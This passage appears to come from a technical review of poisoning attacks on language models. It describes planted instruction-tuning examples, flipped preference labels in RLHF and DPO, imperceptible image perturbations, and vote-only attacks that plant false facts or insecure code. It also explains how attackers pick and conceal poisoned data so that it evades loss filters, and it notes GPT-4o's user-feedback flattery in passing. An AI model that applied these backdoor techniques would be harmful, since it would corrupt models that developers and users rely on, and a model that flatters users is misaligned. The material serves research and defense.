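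Yan and colleagues concede that "backdoor" is a loose term for their attack, since the trigger is the subject of the user's question. A slant on a topic affects everyone who asks about it, whereas most users will never type a rare trigger phrase. Anyone who compares answers on that topic has a fair chance of noticing the slant, but a rare phrase may never appear in a developer's tests. General tests do little to reveal either kind of attack. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3 for the clean model, but its ratings of answers to general questions hardly changed.

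Filtering the training data helped in both studies. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate every training example and dropped those with low ratings. This removed most of the poison in most of their tests, though it worked less well for abortion. Wan and colleagues dropped the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicted worst. That removed half of the poison and cut the error rate from 92.8% to 35.2%. The loss filter worked less well later in training. After six passes over the data, the model had already learned the poison, and removing half of it meant discarding 53% of the data.

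### Does the count or the rate matter?

The experiments with AutoPoison and virtual prompt injection each used a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples and the poison rate rose together. The results therefore can't show which of them matters. Yan and colleagues' 52 examples were 0.1% of their data, but 0.1% of a dataset as large as Olmo 3 Think's would be about 2,270 examples.

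Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several other institutions set out to separate the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they first trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

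The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning as in pretraining. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests in general but comply when a trigger of a few words followed them. The datasets had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success far better than their share of the dataset. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team tuned through OpenAI's public service. When the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

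Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results. With *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it gives

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. Suppose that a company expands its dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 examples and the attacker adds nothing. The formula gives these success rates:

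| Poisoned examples | In a dataset of 10,000 | In a dataset of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 55% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

With 50 poisoned examples, the poison rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05% and the attack works almost as well as before. If only the rate mattered, 50 examples in 100,000 would do no better than 5 in 10,000, for which the formula gives about 1%. The larger dataset does have a small effect, but one or two extra poisoned examples would make up for it. (The formula summarises one set of experiments. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it isn't safe to use far outside the range they tested.)

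### Where the near-constant count applies

The evidence covers pretraining at 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on one 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5-turbo. Every experiment used a fixed trigger and a simple behaviour, such as producing gibberish, switching language, or complying with harmful requests. The results therefore don't show that 250 examples can poison any model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour takes more examples, and the tenfold gap that Yan and colleagues found between slanted answers and altered code suggests that it can. The attacker also wrote every example in full, so the numbers don't apply directly to user votes or agent traces.

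The training settings matter too. In the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Planted examples worked best when mixed evenly through the dataset, and those at the very end did little if the learning rate had fallen by then. So the number needed is nearly constant when a developer adds data and changes nothing else, but it can vary for the same model under different training settings.

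The kind of clean data used also limits what the Llama experiments can show. For each poisoned example, the team included one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals probably helped the model tie its compliance to the trigger. When the researchers enlarged the dataset, they added only harmless examples, which Wan and colleagues' simple model predicts will make little difference. A company might instead add thousands of new refusals, which could weaken the backdoor. The language-switching test partly addresses this concern, because its clean data consisted of ordinary questions with English answers, and the backdoor had to override the habit of answering in English.

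### Larger and newer models

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes an early finding that larger models seemed easier to poison. The evidence is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. In their attack on arbitrary tasks, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant. Shu and colleagues found that larger OPT models picked up the brand name more readily. Yan and colleagues had less success planting code in a 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, and suggest that a larger model may be better at ignoring training data unrelated to the request.

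Results from 2023 already suggested that findings on one model might not hold for the next. AutoPoison affected Llama-2-7B less than the original Llama-7B when 5% of the data or less was poisoned. The slant against Biden that Yan and colleagues planted carried over to GPT-3.5-turbo, but more weakly. The poisoned model gave negative answers 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

Li and colleagues reran representative attacks from the fine-tuning literature in May 2026, using the same hardware and tests for each. They found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. One attack plants a backdoor in one language so that it also works in others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect results for it on larger models, but it failed completely on the models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. The reason may be the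 models' size rather than their age. Still, the percentages from 2023 for AutoPoison and virtual prompt injection are poor estimates for any current model. The underlying weakness was still present in at least one newer model, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 2024 model with a few dozen examples.

Li and colleagues also found that entirely benign examples can weaken the safety training of an instruction-tuned model. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after tuning on contributed data, that alone doesn't show anyone poisoned the data. A developer would need to compare the model with a second copy tuned the same way on data from a trusted source.

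## Dishonest labels in preference tuning

An annotator who compares two responses for a developer can corrupt preference tuning by marking the worse response as better. This gives an attacker less control than planting an instruction-tuning example, because a model wrote both responses. In some of the experiments below, the attacker also writes the prompts or supplies whole pairs, which gives them more control than a user who can only chat and vote.

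False labels can affect the policy directly through DPO, or indirectly through a reward model used in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tends to suppress the effect of false labels when they make up a small share of the data, but can spread it to new topics when the share is larger. With DPO, the model may learn to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative but still rarely write it.

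### How a reward model absorbs false labels

Suppose the cooking company asks its annotators to compare a careful answer about storing leftovers with a careless one. If 5% of them pick the careless answer, the reward model fits its scores to a 95% preference for the careful one. Under the preference formula, this is a score gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The gap would have been larger without the false labels, but the careful answer still scores higher. An attacker would need to control more than half of the labels on comparisons of this kind to reverse the order.

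A trigger makes the attack much easier, for the same reason as in instruction tuning. If the dishonest annotator adds a rare word to every prompt they write, no honest labels on prompts with that word offset theirs.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested this on about 42,500 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had picked the less harmful of two responses. They added a rare word to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of the comparisons. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and measured how often the safer response in a test pair got the higher score.

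| Poison rate | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Reversing every judgement would cut the model's accuracy from 73% to 27%, and at a 10% poison rate the trigger did practically that. At a 0.5% poison rate, or 212 false labels, the model already favored the harmful response slightly more often than not when the trigger was present. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy without the trigger never fell. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was about as easy to poison.

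### What survives reinforcement learning

Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned reward models to train chat models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Like GRPO, PPO has the policy generate responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The backdoor appeared in chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters only when the poison rate reached 5%, ten times the rate that was enough to disrupt the reward model.

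One reason is that reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score gap, while accuracy depends only on which score is higher. As the first section explained, the best solution to the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Suppose harmful answers make up 1% of what the reference model would write, and the poisoned reward model gives them all the same score advantage over every other answer. If that advantage equals β, harmful answers rise to only 2.7% of the output. An advantage of 3β raises them to 17%, and one of 5β to 60%. A reward model that has only just reversed its ranking therefore barely changes the policy. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the reversed gaps grew as the poison rate rose.

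The policy must also sometimes write a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, or it can't learn that such answers earn a high reward. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the annotators' prompts during PPO, so poisoning more comparisons also adds more prompts with the trigger to that stage. If the developer used a separate set of prompts, poisoning would probably not have this effect, because the trigger would never appear during PPO.

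Once the attack crossed the threshold, reinforcement learning extended the trigger to topics that the attacker had not poisoned. Instruction tuning alone, on the same data with the same 5% or 10% poisoned, did not produce a universal backdoor. Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to PPO's ability to generalise.

The threshold fell to 3% when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but the backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics. It also fell to 3% when they ran PPO for two passes over the data, though the effect was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. They take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more here than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees, whereas in the instruction-tuning experiments the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant.

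Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be more than a real attacker could manage. They suggest that the method resists small attacks because it already has to cope with honest annotators who disagree. But they took the responses from an existing dataset instead of generating them with the model under attack, and assumed that nobody checked the labels, so the threshold could differ in a live system.

### What changes when DPO replaces the reward model

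DPO removes two of the obstacles an attacker faces in the reinforcement-learning route. The false label trains the policy directly, so its effect doesn't have to survive a second round of training. The policy also doesn't have to write the harmful response, because the text is already in the dataset. As the first section explained, DPO gives a false label more weight the more strongly it contradicts the policy's own ranking.

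DPO also trains the model only on the responses in the dataset. Under PPO, the model generated new harmful answers and was rewarded for them, which helped the backdoor spread.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) concluded that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion after testing both methods against the same kind of attack. Earlier attacks had mostly relied on fixed triggers, either a rare word or, as in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a small set of natural phrases. Dutta and colleagues wanted a backdoor that violent requests from angry users would trigger, whatever the exact wording. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of angry sentences, attached a selection of them to violent prompts, and marked the more harmful response to each prompt as preferred.

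The table shows how often Gemma-2B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to violent requests with the trigger. The model had not seen the tested angry sentences in training.

| Trigger | Poison rate | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Rare word | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| New angry sentences | 1% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| New angry sentences | 10% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

DPO was more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons, by four to seven percentage points, and slightly less vulnerable in the fourth. On this evidence, the choice of algorithm makes a modest difference.

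Even with PPO, backdoors appeared here at a poison rate of 1%, well below Rando and Tramèr's threshold. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and a narrow target had also lowered the threshold in Rando and Tramèr's study. Dutta and colleagues' models were also less safe to begin with. The Gemma models trained with DPO gave harmful answers to more than 20% of normal inputs. After training with only the rare word as a trigger, at a 1% poison rate, Gemma still gave harmful answers to 38.8% of violent requests with angry sentences, a trigger it had never learned. That figure is the baseline for the 61.7% in the table.

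### Which labels to flip

Without a trigger, an attacker gains little by flipping labels at random. If 100 comparisons all favor safe answers and an attacker flips five, the net push toward safe answers falls from 100 to 90 (95 minus five), which weakens the model's preference but doesn't reverse it.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested flipping preference labels at random against flipping selected ones, on about 102,000 comparisons. To select the labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, few of them active at once. They picked 32 features related to safety, such as one for content that promotes harm, and measured how strongly the two responses in each pair differed on them. They then flipped the labels of the pairs that most clearly taught the reward model to prefer safe answers.

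The table gives the scores of a 1-billion-parameter reward model on a standard test after 5% of the labels were flipped. The "largest reward gap" method, from Pathmanathan and colleagues, selects pairs by how far apart a clean reward model scores the two responses.

| Labels flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
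| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The feature-based method lowered the safety score to 83.1 by flipping only 0.5% of the labels, or about 510. Flipping ten times as many at random had no such effect. Flipping pairs with large reward gaps also ruined the chat score, which would alert a developer, whereas the feature-based flips left it intact. Shi and colleagues trained only reward models, so their results don't show how much of the damage would remain after reinforcement learning.

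Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, explain mathematically why the choice matters. They study DPO with a simplified policy that describes each response by a list of numbers, its features ψ, and gives a higher probability to responses whose weighted features add up to more. Let Δψ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and let *s* be the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the honest label. The gradient of the loss for this pair is

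$$g_{\text{honest}}=-\beta(1-s)\,\Delta\psi,\qquad g_{\text{flipped}}=\beta s\,\Delta\psi$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives βΔψ. The *s* cancels, so flipping a given label shifts the gradient by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the policy has learned so far. An attacker who wants a particular final policy can work out the total shift it requires, then look for a set of pairs whose shifts add up to it.

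In this model, one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If β is 0.1 and the attacker needs a total shift of length 10, the attack takes at least 50 flips, and 50 are enough only if each one produces the maximum shift in exactly the right direction. If the average flip contributes a tenth of that in the right direction, the attacker needs 500. Any shift in other directions changes behaviour that the attacker may have wanted to leave alone. Some targets can't be reached with any number of flips, because no combination of the available pairs gives the required shift.

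The effect of flipping a label is harder to predict in a real language model. Yang and colleagues show that for other kinds of policy, the shift a flip causes generally depends on the current weights, so an attacker would have to estimate it. The attacker also needs to see the dataset before choosing which labels to flip, but an annotator normally sees only their own share of the work.

### Hiding the false labels

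The most effective label flips may also be the easiest to spot, because they contradict obvious judgements. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make flips that were harder to notice. They wanted a model to write longer answers, which cost more to generate, without becoming noticeably less safe. They took safety comparisons in which the shorter response was preferred and kept those whose two responses received nearly equal scores from a clean reward model. They then flipped the labels on the pairs that differed most in length.

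A flipped label is harder to detect when the two scores are nearly equal, because the flip changes the training loss by exactly the gap between them. If the gap is 0.2, the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which wouldn't stand out in data with a lot of honest disagreement. A gap of 4 raises it from 0.02 to 4.02, and a filter for high losses would probably catch that.

Wang and colleagues flipped a chosen 5% of the labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. Its answers averaged 85.6 tokens, compared with 63.1 for a model trained on clean data, and were longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of prompts. With random flips among suitable pairs, that figure was 57.1%. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the chosen flips and to 13.7% with the random ones. At a 1% poison rate, the chosen flips had no advantage. When the researchers skipped the selection for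 near-equal scores, answers grew to 116 tokens but 16.7% were harmful, so the attack was stronger but harder to conceal.

Removing the 5% of training examples with the highest loss was only a partial defence. The poisoned model's answers were still longer than the clean model's on 65.3% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12.0%, perhaps because the filter also discarded useful honest examples.

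Attackers don't always need to select which comparisons to poison carefully. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, and for the reward model this worked about as well as picking them at random. With a rare-word trigger, no honest labels compete with the false ones, so almost any flipped pair has the same effect. Selection mattered again when the trigger was a broad category. Dutta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B at a 10% poison rate, using 2,000 angry sentences as triggers. When they picked the sentences at random, the model gave harmful answers to 63.4% of requests with new angry sentences. When they selected 2,000 to represent the whole range of angry sentences, it gave harmful answers to 85.6%.

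An attacker may not need false labels if the model also learns from images. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned DPO for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They left every prompt, response and label correct and changed only the pixels, by amounts too small for people to notice. In one test, they tried to make the model identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognising Biden.

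The method works because the direction of a DPO update depends on how the model represents the image as well as on the label. Jian and Yang adjusted the pixels until the update from an honest comparison pointed in nearly the same direction as one that would teach the false identification. A human reviewer checking the labels would find them correct. They report success rates of up to 98% with 2% poisoned data. The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights to calculate the pixel changes, so the threat is greatest when a developer tunes a publicly available model on contributed images.

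### Preferring an answer without producing it

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) obtained a much weaker result with DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* studies an attacker who offers developers a dataset that raises their score on a well-known test and plants a backdoor. With instruction tuning, the backdoor worked in 82% to 100% of cases at poison rates between 2% and 10%.

For DPO, Wu and colleagues adapted the training procedure of *PoisonBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for attacks on preference data. They poisoned 10% of the comparisons with prompts about artificial intelligence. In each of these, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. They measured both the models' preferences and the text they generated.

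| | Pythia-2.8B before DPO | Pythia-2.8B after DPO | Qwen2.5-7B before DPO | Qwen2.5-7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the attacker's response is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Both models had learned the false preference almost perfectly, yet Qwen expressed it in only 7% of its answers. To see how this is possible, suppose the cooking assistant is asked about the small town. It assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to one answer that recommends the olive oil, and 10 in 10,000 to the same answer without the oil. After DPO on this pair, the probabilities are 3 and 1 in 10,000. The assistant now prefers the answer with the oil by three to one, but it will still write something else in 9,996 cases out of 10,000. The oil will appear in those other answers only if the update also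 made it more likely outside the pair.

Likelihood displacement, described in the first section, can even make the attacker's answer rarer while the preference for it grows. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that the weak result may occur because DPO optimizes the relative probability of two responses, whereas instruction tuning directly raises the probability of the attacker's text.

The similarity of the paired responses may have made this worse. If two responses differ in only a few phrases, DPO can fit the label by changing the probabilities of those phrases in their original context, which the model may never reach when it writes its own response.

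However, a simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the models memorised the training pairs without learning a general rule. Wu and colleagues measured preferences on those pairs, but measured answers on new prompts. Models that had only memorised the pairs might not prefer a negative answer to a new prompt, even when shown both options. Measuring preferences on new pairs would help to separate the two explanations. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

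Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, reached 85.6% with DPO at the same poison rate. They had also put poisoned examples into the earlier instruction tuning, so the model had already been trained to write the attacker's responses. Wu and colleagues started from models with clean instruction tuning.

The effect of poisoning also depends on how common the behaviour was beforehand. If poisoning multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 7.4, one that starts at 25% rises to 71%, but one that starts at 1% rises to only 7%. Harmful compliance was already common in Dutta and colleagues' models, whereas unprompted criticism of AI was rare in Wu and colleagues'. An attacker who uses DPO therefore has a much better chance of strengthening something the model already does fairly often than of introducing something it almost never does.

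## Attacks that need only prompts and votes

Like any other chatbot user, an unprivileged attacker can type prompts and rate the answers, but can't write the answers or add examples to a dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues found that this access can be enough to make a model prefer a false statement to a true one after its next round of training. There is much less evidence that votes can make a model state the falsehood in answer to an ordinary question, although in one experiment votes did lead a model to write insecure code.

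Chen, Guo and colleagues had already poisoned alignment training with prompts alone in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024). Without explicit knowledge of the target model, they used prompts that distorted the reward signal and made the model perform worse. Hilel and colleagues added votes and targeted specific claims, such as a false headline about a company. They released their first version in 2025 and presented a revised one in 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

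### Why votes seemed safe

Hilel and colleagues list three reasons why developers considered it safe to train on votes. First, a service collects votes from so many people that a single dishonest user should hardly matter. Second, researchers often described preference tuning as shallow, able to change a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse but not what it knows. (Meta's chatbot changed in this shallow way when it picked up the habit of saying goodbye from users' heart reactions.) Third, users can only rate what the model has written.

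The experiments take these assumptions in a different order. The researchers first gave an imaginary attacker full control over the poisoned records, including the responses, to find out whether votes can change knowledge at all. They then limited the attacker to prompts and votes. Finally, they varied the number of honest votes to see how much these protect the model.

Training on votes had already caused problems without an attacker. In 2025, OpenAI reported that user feedback had contributed to a version of GPT-4o flattering its users.

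### Getting the model to write the answer

The attacker isn't allowed to write responses, so they put the response they want into the prompt. They give the model two statements, one false and one ordinary, and ask it to pick one at random and reply with nothing else. They upvote the reply if it is the false statement and can downvote it if it is the ordinary one. The resulting record looks like any other, with a user's prompt, the model's reply, and the user's vote.

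This works only if the model complies with the request. Hilel and colleagues measured how often three models returned the attacker's statement. GPT-5 returned it in 43% of answers, over five trials of 30 answers each. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 returned it in an average of 46.67% of answers, over three trials of 300 answers. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023, included it in 68% of answers, sometimes with extra text.

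This was the only test that involved GPT-5. It shows that a model far stronger than Zephyr will also supply the material for an attack. But Hilel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on any votes, so the test is not evidence that GPT-5 would learn from them.

### Why an even chance works best

Why ask for a random choice, when the attacker could simply tell the model to repeat the false statement? A model with only two possible answers is enough to show the reason. Let *p* be the probability of the answer the attacker wants and 1 − *p* that of the ordinary answer. The probability depends on the difference *s* between the two answers' scores, with *p* = σ(*s*). An upvote on the wanted answer raises *s* in proportion to

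$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p$$

An answer that the model already gives almost every time has little room to rise, so an upvote on it achieves little. But the attacker can cast the upvote only when the answer appears, which happens with probability *p*. The expected push from one prompt is therefore proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5.

The contributor who wanted the cooking assistant to recommend a brand of olive oil asked 1,000 questions about the town, and the company trained on a fifth of its votes. The assistant named the brand 30% of the time. The table shows how the result would change if that percentage were different. One upvote can produce a push of at most 1.

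| How often the assistant names the brand | Upvoted replies used in training | Push from each reply | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 30% | 60 | 0.70 | 42 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 90% | 180 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 99% | 198 | 0.01 | 2 |

If the prompt makes the assistant name the brand 99% of the time, the contributor collects almost 200 upvoted replies but gains no more than from the two they would get at 1%. The curve is fairly flat near 50%, so the model doesn't need to be good at choosing randomly. At the rates that Hilel and colleagues measured, GPT-5 and Qwen would provide at least 98% of the maximum push and Zephyr 87%. Downvoting the ordinary answer as well doubles the effect, because that answer appears with probability 1 − *p* and a downvote on it raises *s* in proportion to *p*, which adds another *p*(1 − *p*).

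By the same calculation, an attacker who can only upvote has less influence per prompt than one who can write the response. Each finished example planted in an instruction-tuning dataset gives a push of 1 − *p*, however rarely the model would have given that answer. If *p* is 1%, that is 0.99 per example, compared with an average of 0.0099 per prompt for the attacker who can only upvote. The request for a random choice removes most of this disadvantage, because at 50% the two figures are 0.5 and 0.25.

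Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that when a model learns from rewards for its own answers, the expected update for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the reward shrinks, even if the average reward is low. For a reward that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* does. Their theorem covers reinforcement learning rather than KTO, the method Hilel and colleagues used on stored votes, but the attacker faces the same obstacle when the model generates the answers.

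Razin and colleagues also found that a short round of instruction tuning can overcome the obstacle in ordinary training, by making good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find them. On some datasets, tuning on only 1% of the inputs let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after tuning on all of them. The attacker's prompt has a similar effect without changing the weights, because it makes a rare answer common for the length of one conversation.

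When training starts from the reference model, the reward in the KTO formula is zero for every answer to every prompt. Hilel and colleagues give a starting reward near zero as another reason for choosing a balanced prompt, but this can't explain why a balanced prompt works better than a lopsided one.

Even so, the attack may not affect anyone else. The votes change how the model responds to the attacker's own odd request, which ordinary users will never type. The change can reach their questions only because all prompts share the same weights, and only experiments can determine how much of it carries over.

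### Teaching false statements

For the main experiments, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and represented honest users' votes. The researchers made one pass over the data and updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, instead of the model's own 7 billion.

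The researchers invented two animals that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Each test question was about one of these animals and had two possible answers, one from the attacker's set of invented facts and one from an unpoisoned model. The tested model counted as poisoned on a question if it gave the invented fact the higher probability.

Before training, this happened on 5% of the questions. It rose to 97% when the hypothetical attacker could write the responses. With only prompts and votes, it reached 51%, or 65% if the attacker also added the ordinary question ("what is this animal?") to the end of the prompt. The 14-point gain suggests that it helps to make the training prompt more like the question the attacker wants to influence.

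The model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell from 63.2% to 62.9% in the experiment with full control and stayed around 60% in the others. A developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

These results are evidence against the view that preference tuning can change only style. They also show that the ban on writing responses weakens the attack but does not stop it. But "knowledge" is a strong word for what the model gained. The configuration files in Hilel and colleagues' appendix use a single file of invented facts for both training and evaluation. Some of the test statements may therefore have appeared word for word in training, and even the new ones repeated the central claim about where the animal lives.

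The second set of targets was more realistic. The researchers planted four false financial headlines, about Apple, the S&P 500, the Federal Reserve and unemployment in the United States. The share of questions on which the model preferred the false headline rose from 34% to 80.7%. (On their workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues give 86.7%.)

They call this result conservative because the attack had to work against a model that was already unreliable on such questions. But the high initial error rate may have made the attack easier. A model that already prefers a false headline a third of the time probably rates the options almost equally on many of the other questions, so a small change would be enough to flip its preference.

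In the third experiment, the attacker wanted the model to write Python programs that connect to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's security certificate. Without that check, someone on the network can pose as the exchange and read what the program sends. The attacker asked for a program that connects to the exchange and told the model to decide at random whether to leave out the check. In the multiple-choice test, the model preferred the insecure version in 53% of cases, up from 0–3%.

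It is unclear how many votes this took. The 2025 version of the paper by Hilel and colleagues reports the 53% with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, so the attacker would have needed 2,000 poisoned examples. The revised version reports the same figure with 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, so the attacker would have needed 200.

### How far honest votes dilute the attack

Hilel and colleagues used the financial headlines again to test whether ordinary examples dilute the poisoned ones. They combined between 0 and 1,000 poisoned examples with between 0 and 10,000 ordinary ones and trained 240 models for each combination, 60 per headline. With far more repetition than in most poisoning studies, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

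The 2025 version gives these shares of questions on which the model preferred the false headline:

| Ordinary examples | No poisoned examples | 1,000 poisoned examples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 41 points |

Using five times as many ordinary examples cut the poison rate from 33% to 9% but reduced the effect of the attack by only about 30%. If only the poison rate mattered, the effect should have fallen much more. Souly and colleagues found a similar result for planted instruction-tuning examples, although dilution weakened the attack somewhat more here.

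The revised version makes a stronger claim, which conflicts with the earlier one. Hilel and colleagues now report the 73% success rate for 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones, whereas the earlier version reported it for 1,000 poisoned examples. Both could be true only if ten times as many poisoned examples made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the steady rise the researchers describe. Until they clear this up, it is safer to conclude only that the attack worked at a poison rate of about 9%. Whether it works as well at 1% matters a great deal in practice, because a single user of a large service would struggle to supply even 1% of the votes.

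The ordinary examples were also poorly suited to counteracting the attack. Hilel and colleagues chose UltraFeedback because Zephyr had already been trained on it, so the honest votes would barely change the model. Those votes also weren't about Apple's production plans or the unemployment rate. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback changes the weights in directions mostly unrelated to the attack and so can't cancel it. Wan and colleagues' simple classifier gives reason to expect the same.

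On a real service, thousands of people might ask about the S&P 500 in the same week and upvote correct answers. The experiments didn't include these votes, which would work against the attacker's.

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who train models on users' follow-up messages, taught Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences of a simulated user, one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The model kept the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones, so the first survived 1,000 interactions about other things. Contradictory feedback did remove the learned behaviour in their experiment with reversed tastes. If votes work the same way, a large user base protects the subjects that many people ask about but does little for obscure ones.

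### Preferring a statement and writing it

People usually ask chatbots open questions rather than giving them two statements to choose from, so Hilel and colleagues repeated the tests without the options and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 1. Repeating the false claim accounted for 70% of the score, and subtler signs, such as unexplained suspicion, accounted for 30%. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4, so subtle signs alone were not enough. For code, they looked directly at whether the program left out the certificate check.

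| Target | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% to 65% | Almost never, except with very large amounts of poison |
| False financial headlines | 34% | 80.7% | Almost never, except with very large amounts of poison |
| Insecure code | 0% to 3% | 53% | 60% |

For the animals and the headlines, the researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. None of the nine combinations worked. Even after 2,000 poisoned examples, the model answered open questions much as it had before. In what they call a preliminary experiment, they then poisoned half of a 10,000-example dataset, and 16% of the model's answers were poisoned. On the poster, Hilel and colleagues report 11% for the invented animals and 8% for the headlines, again with a large amount of training data.

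They conclude that enough poisoned feedback can overcome the barrier. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on one configuration, in which the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data both increased. If the larger share made the difference, the result has little bearing on a lone attacker, who will never cast half of a service's votes.

Different training settings may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. For the open questions, the researchers lowered the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes over the data, because the model otherwise tended to collapse. The learning rate multiplied by the number of passes was thus 40% lower than for the multiple-choice tests. This can't explain the whole gap, since insecure code appeared in most of the open answers.

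Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model is already capable of, such as writing a careless program, than to make it contradict information it has already learned. Wu and colleagues' study is consistent with this, since their poisoned DPO models learned to rank the attacker's text first but seldom produced it.

The form of the attacker's prompt suggests another explanation, which is compatible with theirs. For the animals and the headlines, the prompt already contains the false statement, and the model only has to copy it. Suppose the statement has 15 tokens. At the first token, the model chooses between the two statements with a probability of about 0.5. It then copies the other 14, each with a probability of perhaps 0.99. The training push on each token is one minus its probability, so the first token receives 0.5 and the other 14 together receive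 0.14. Training therefore mostly teaches the model which statement to pick, and very little about writing the statement when the prompt doesn't supply the words. An open question requires the model to write it unprompted, but a multiple-choice question looks a lot like the attacker's prompt.

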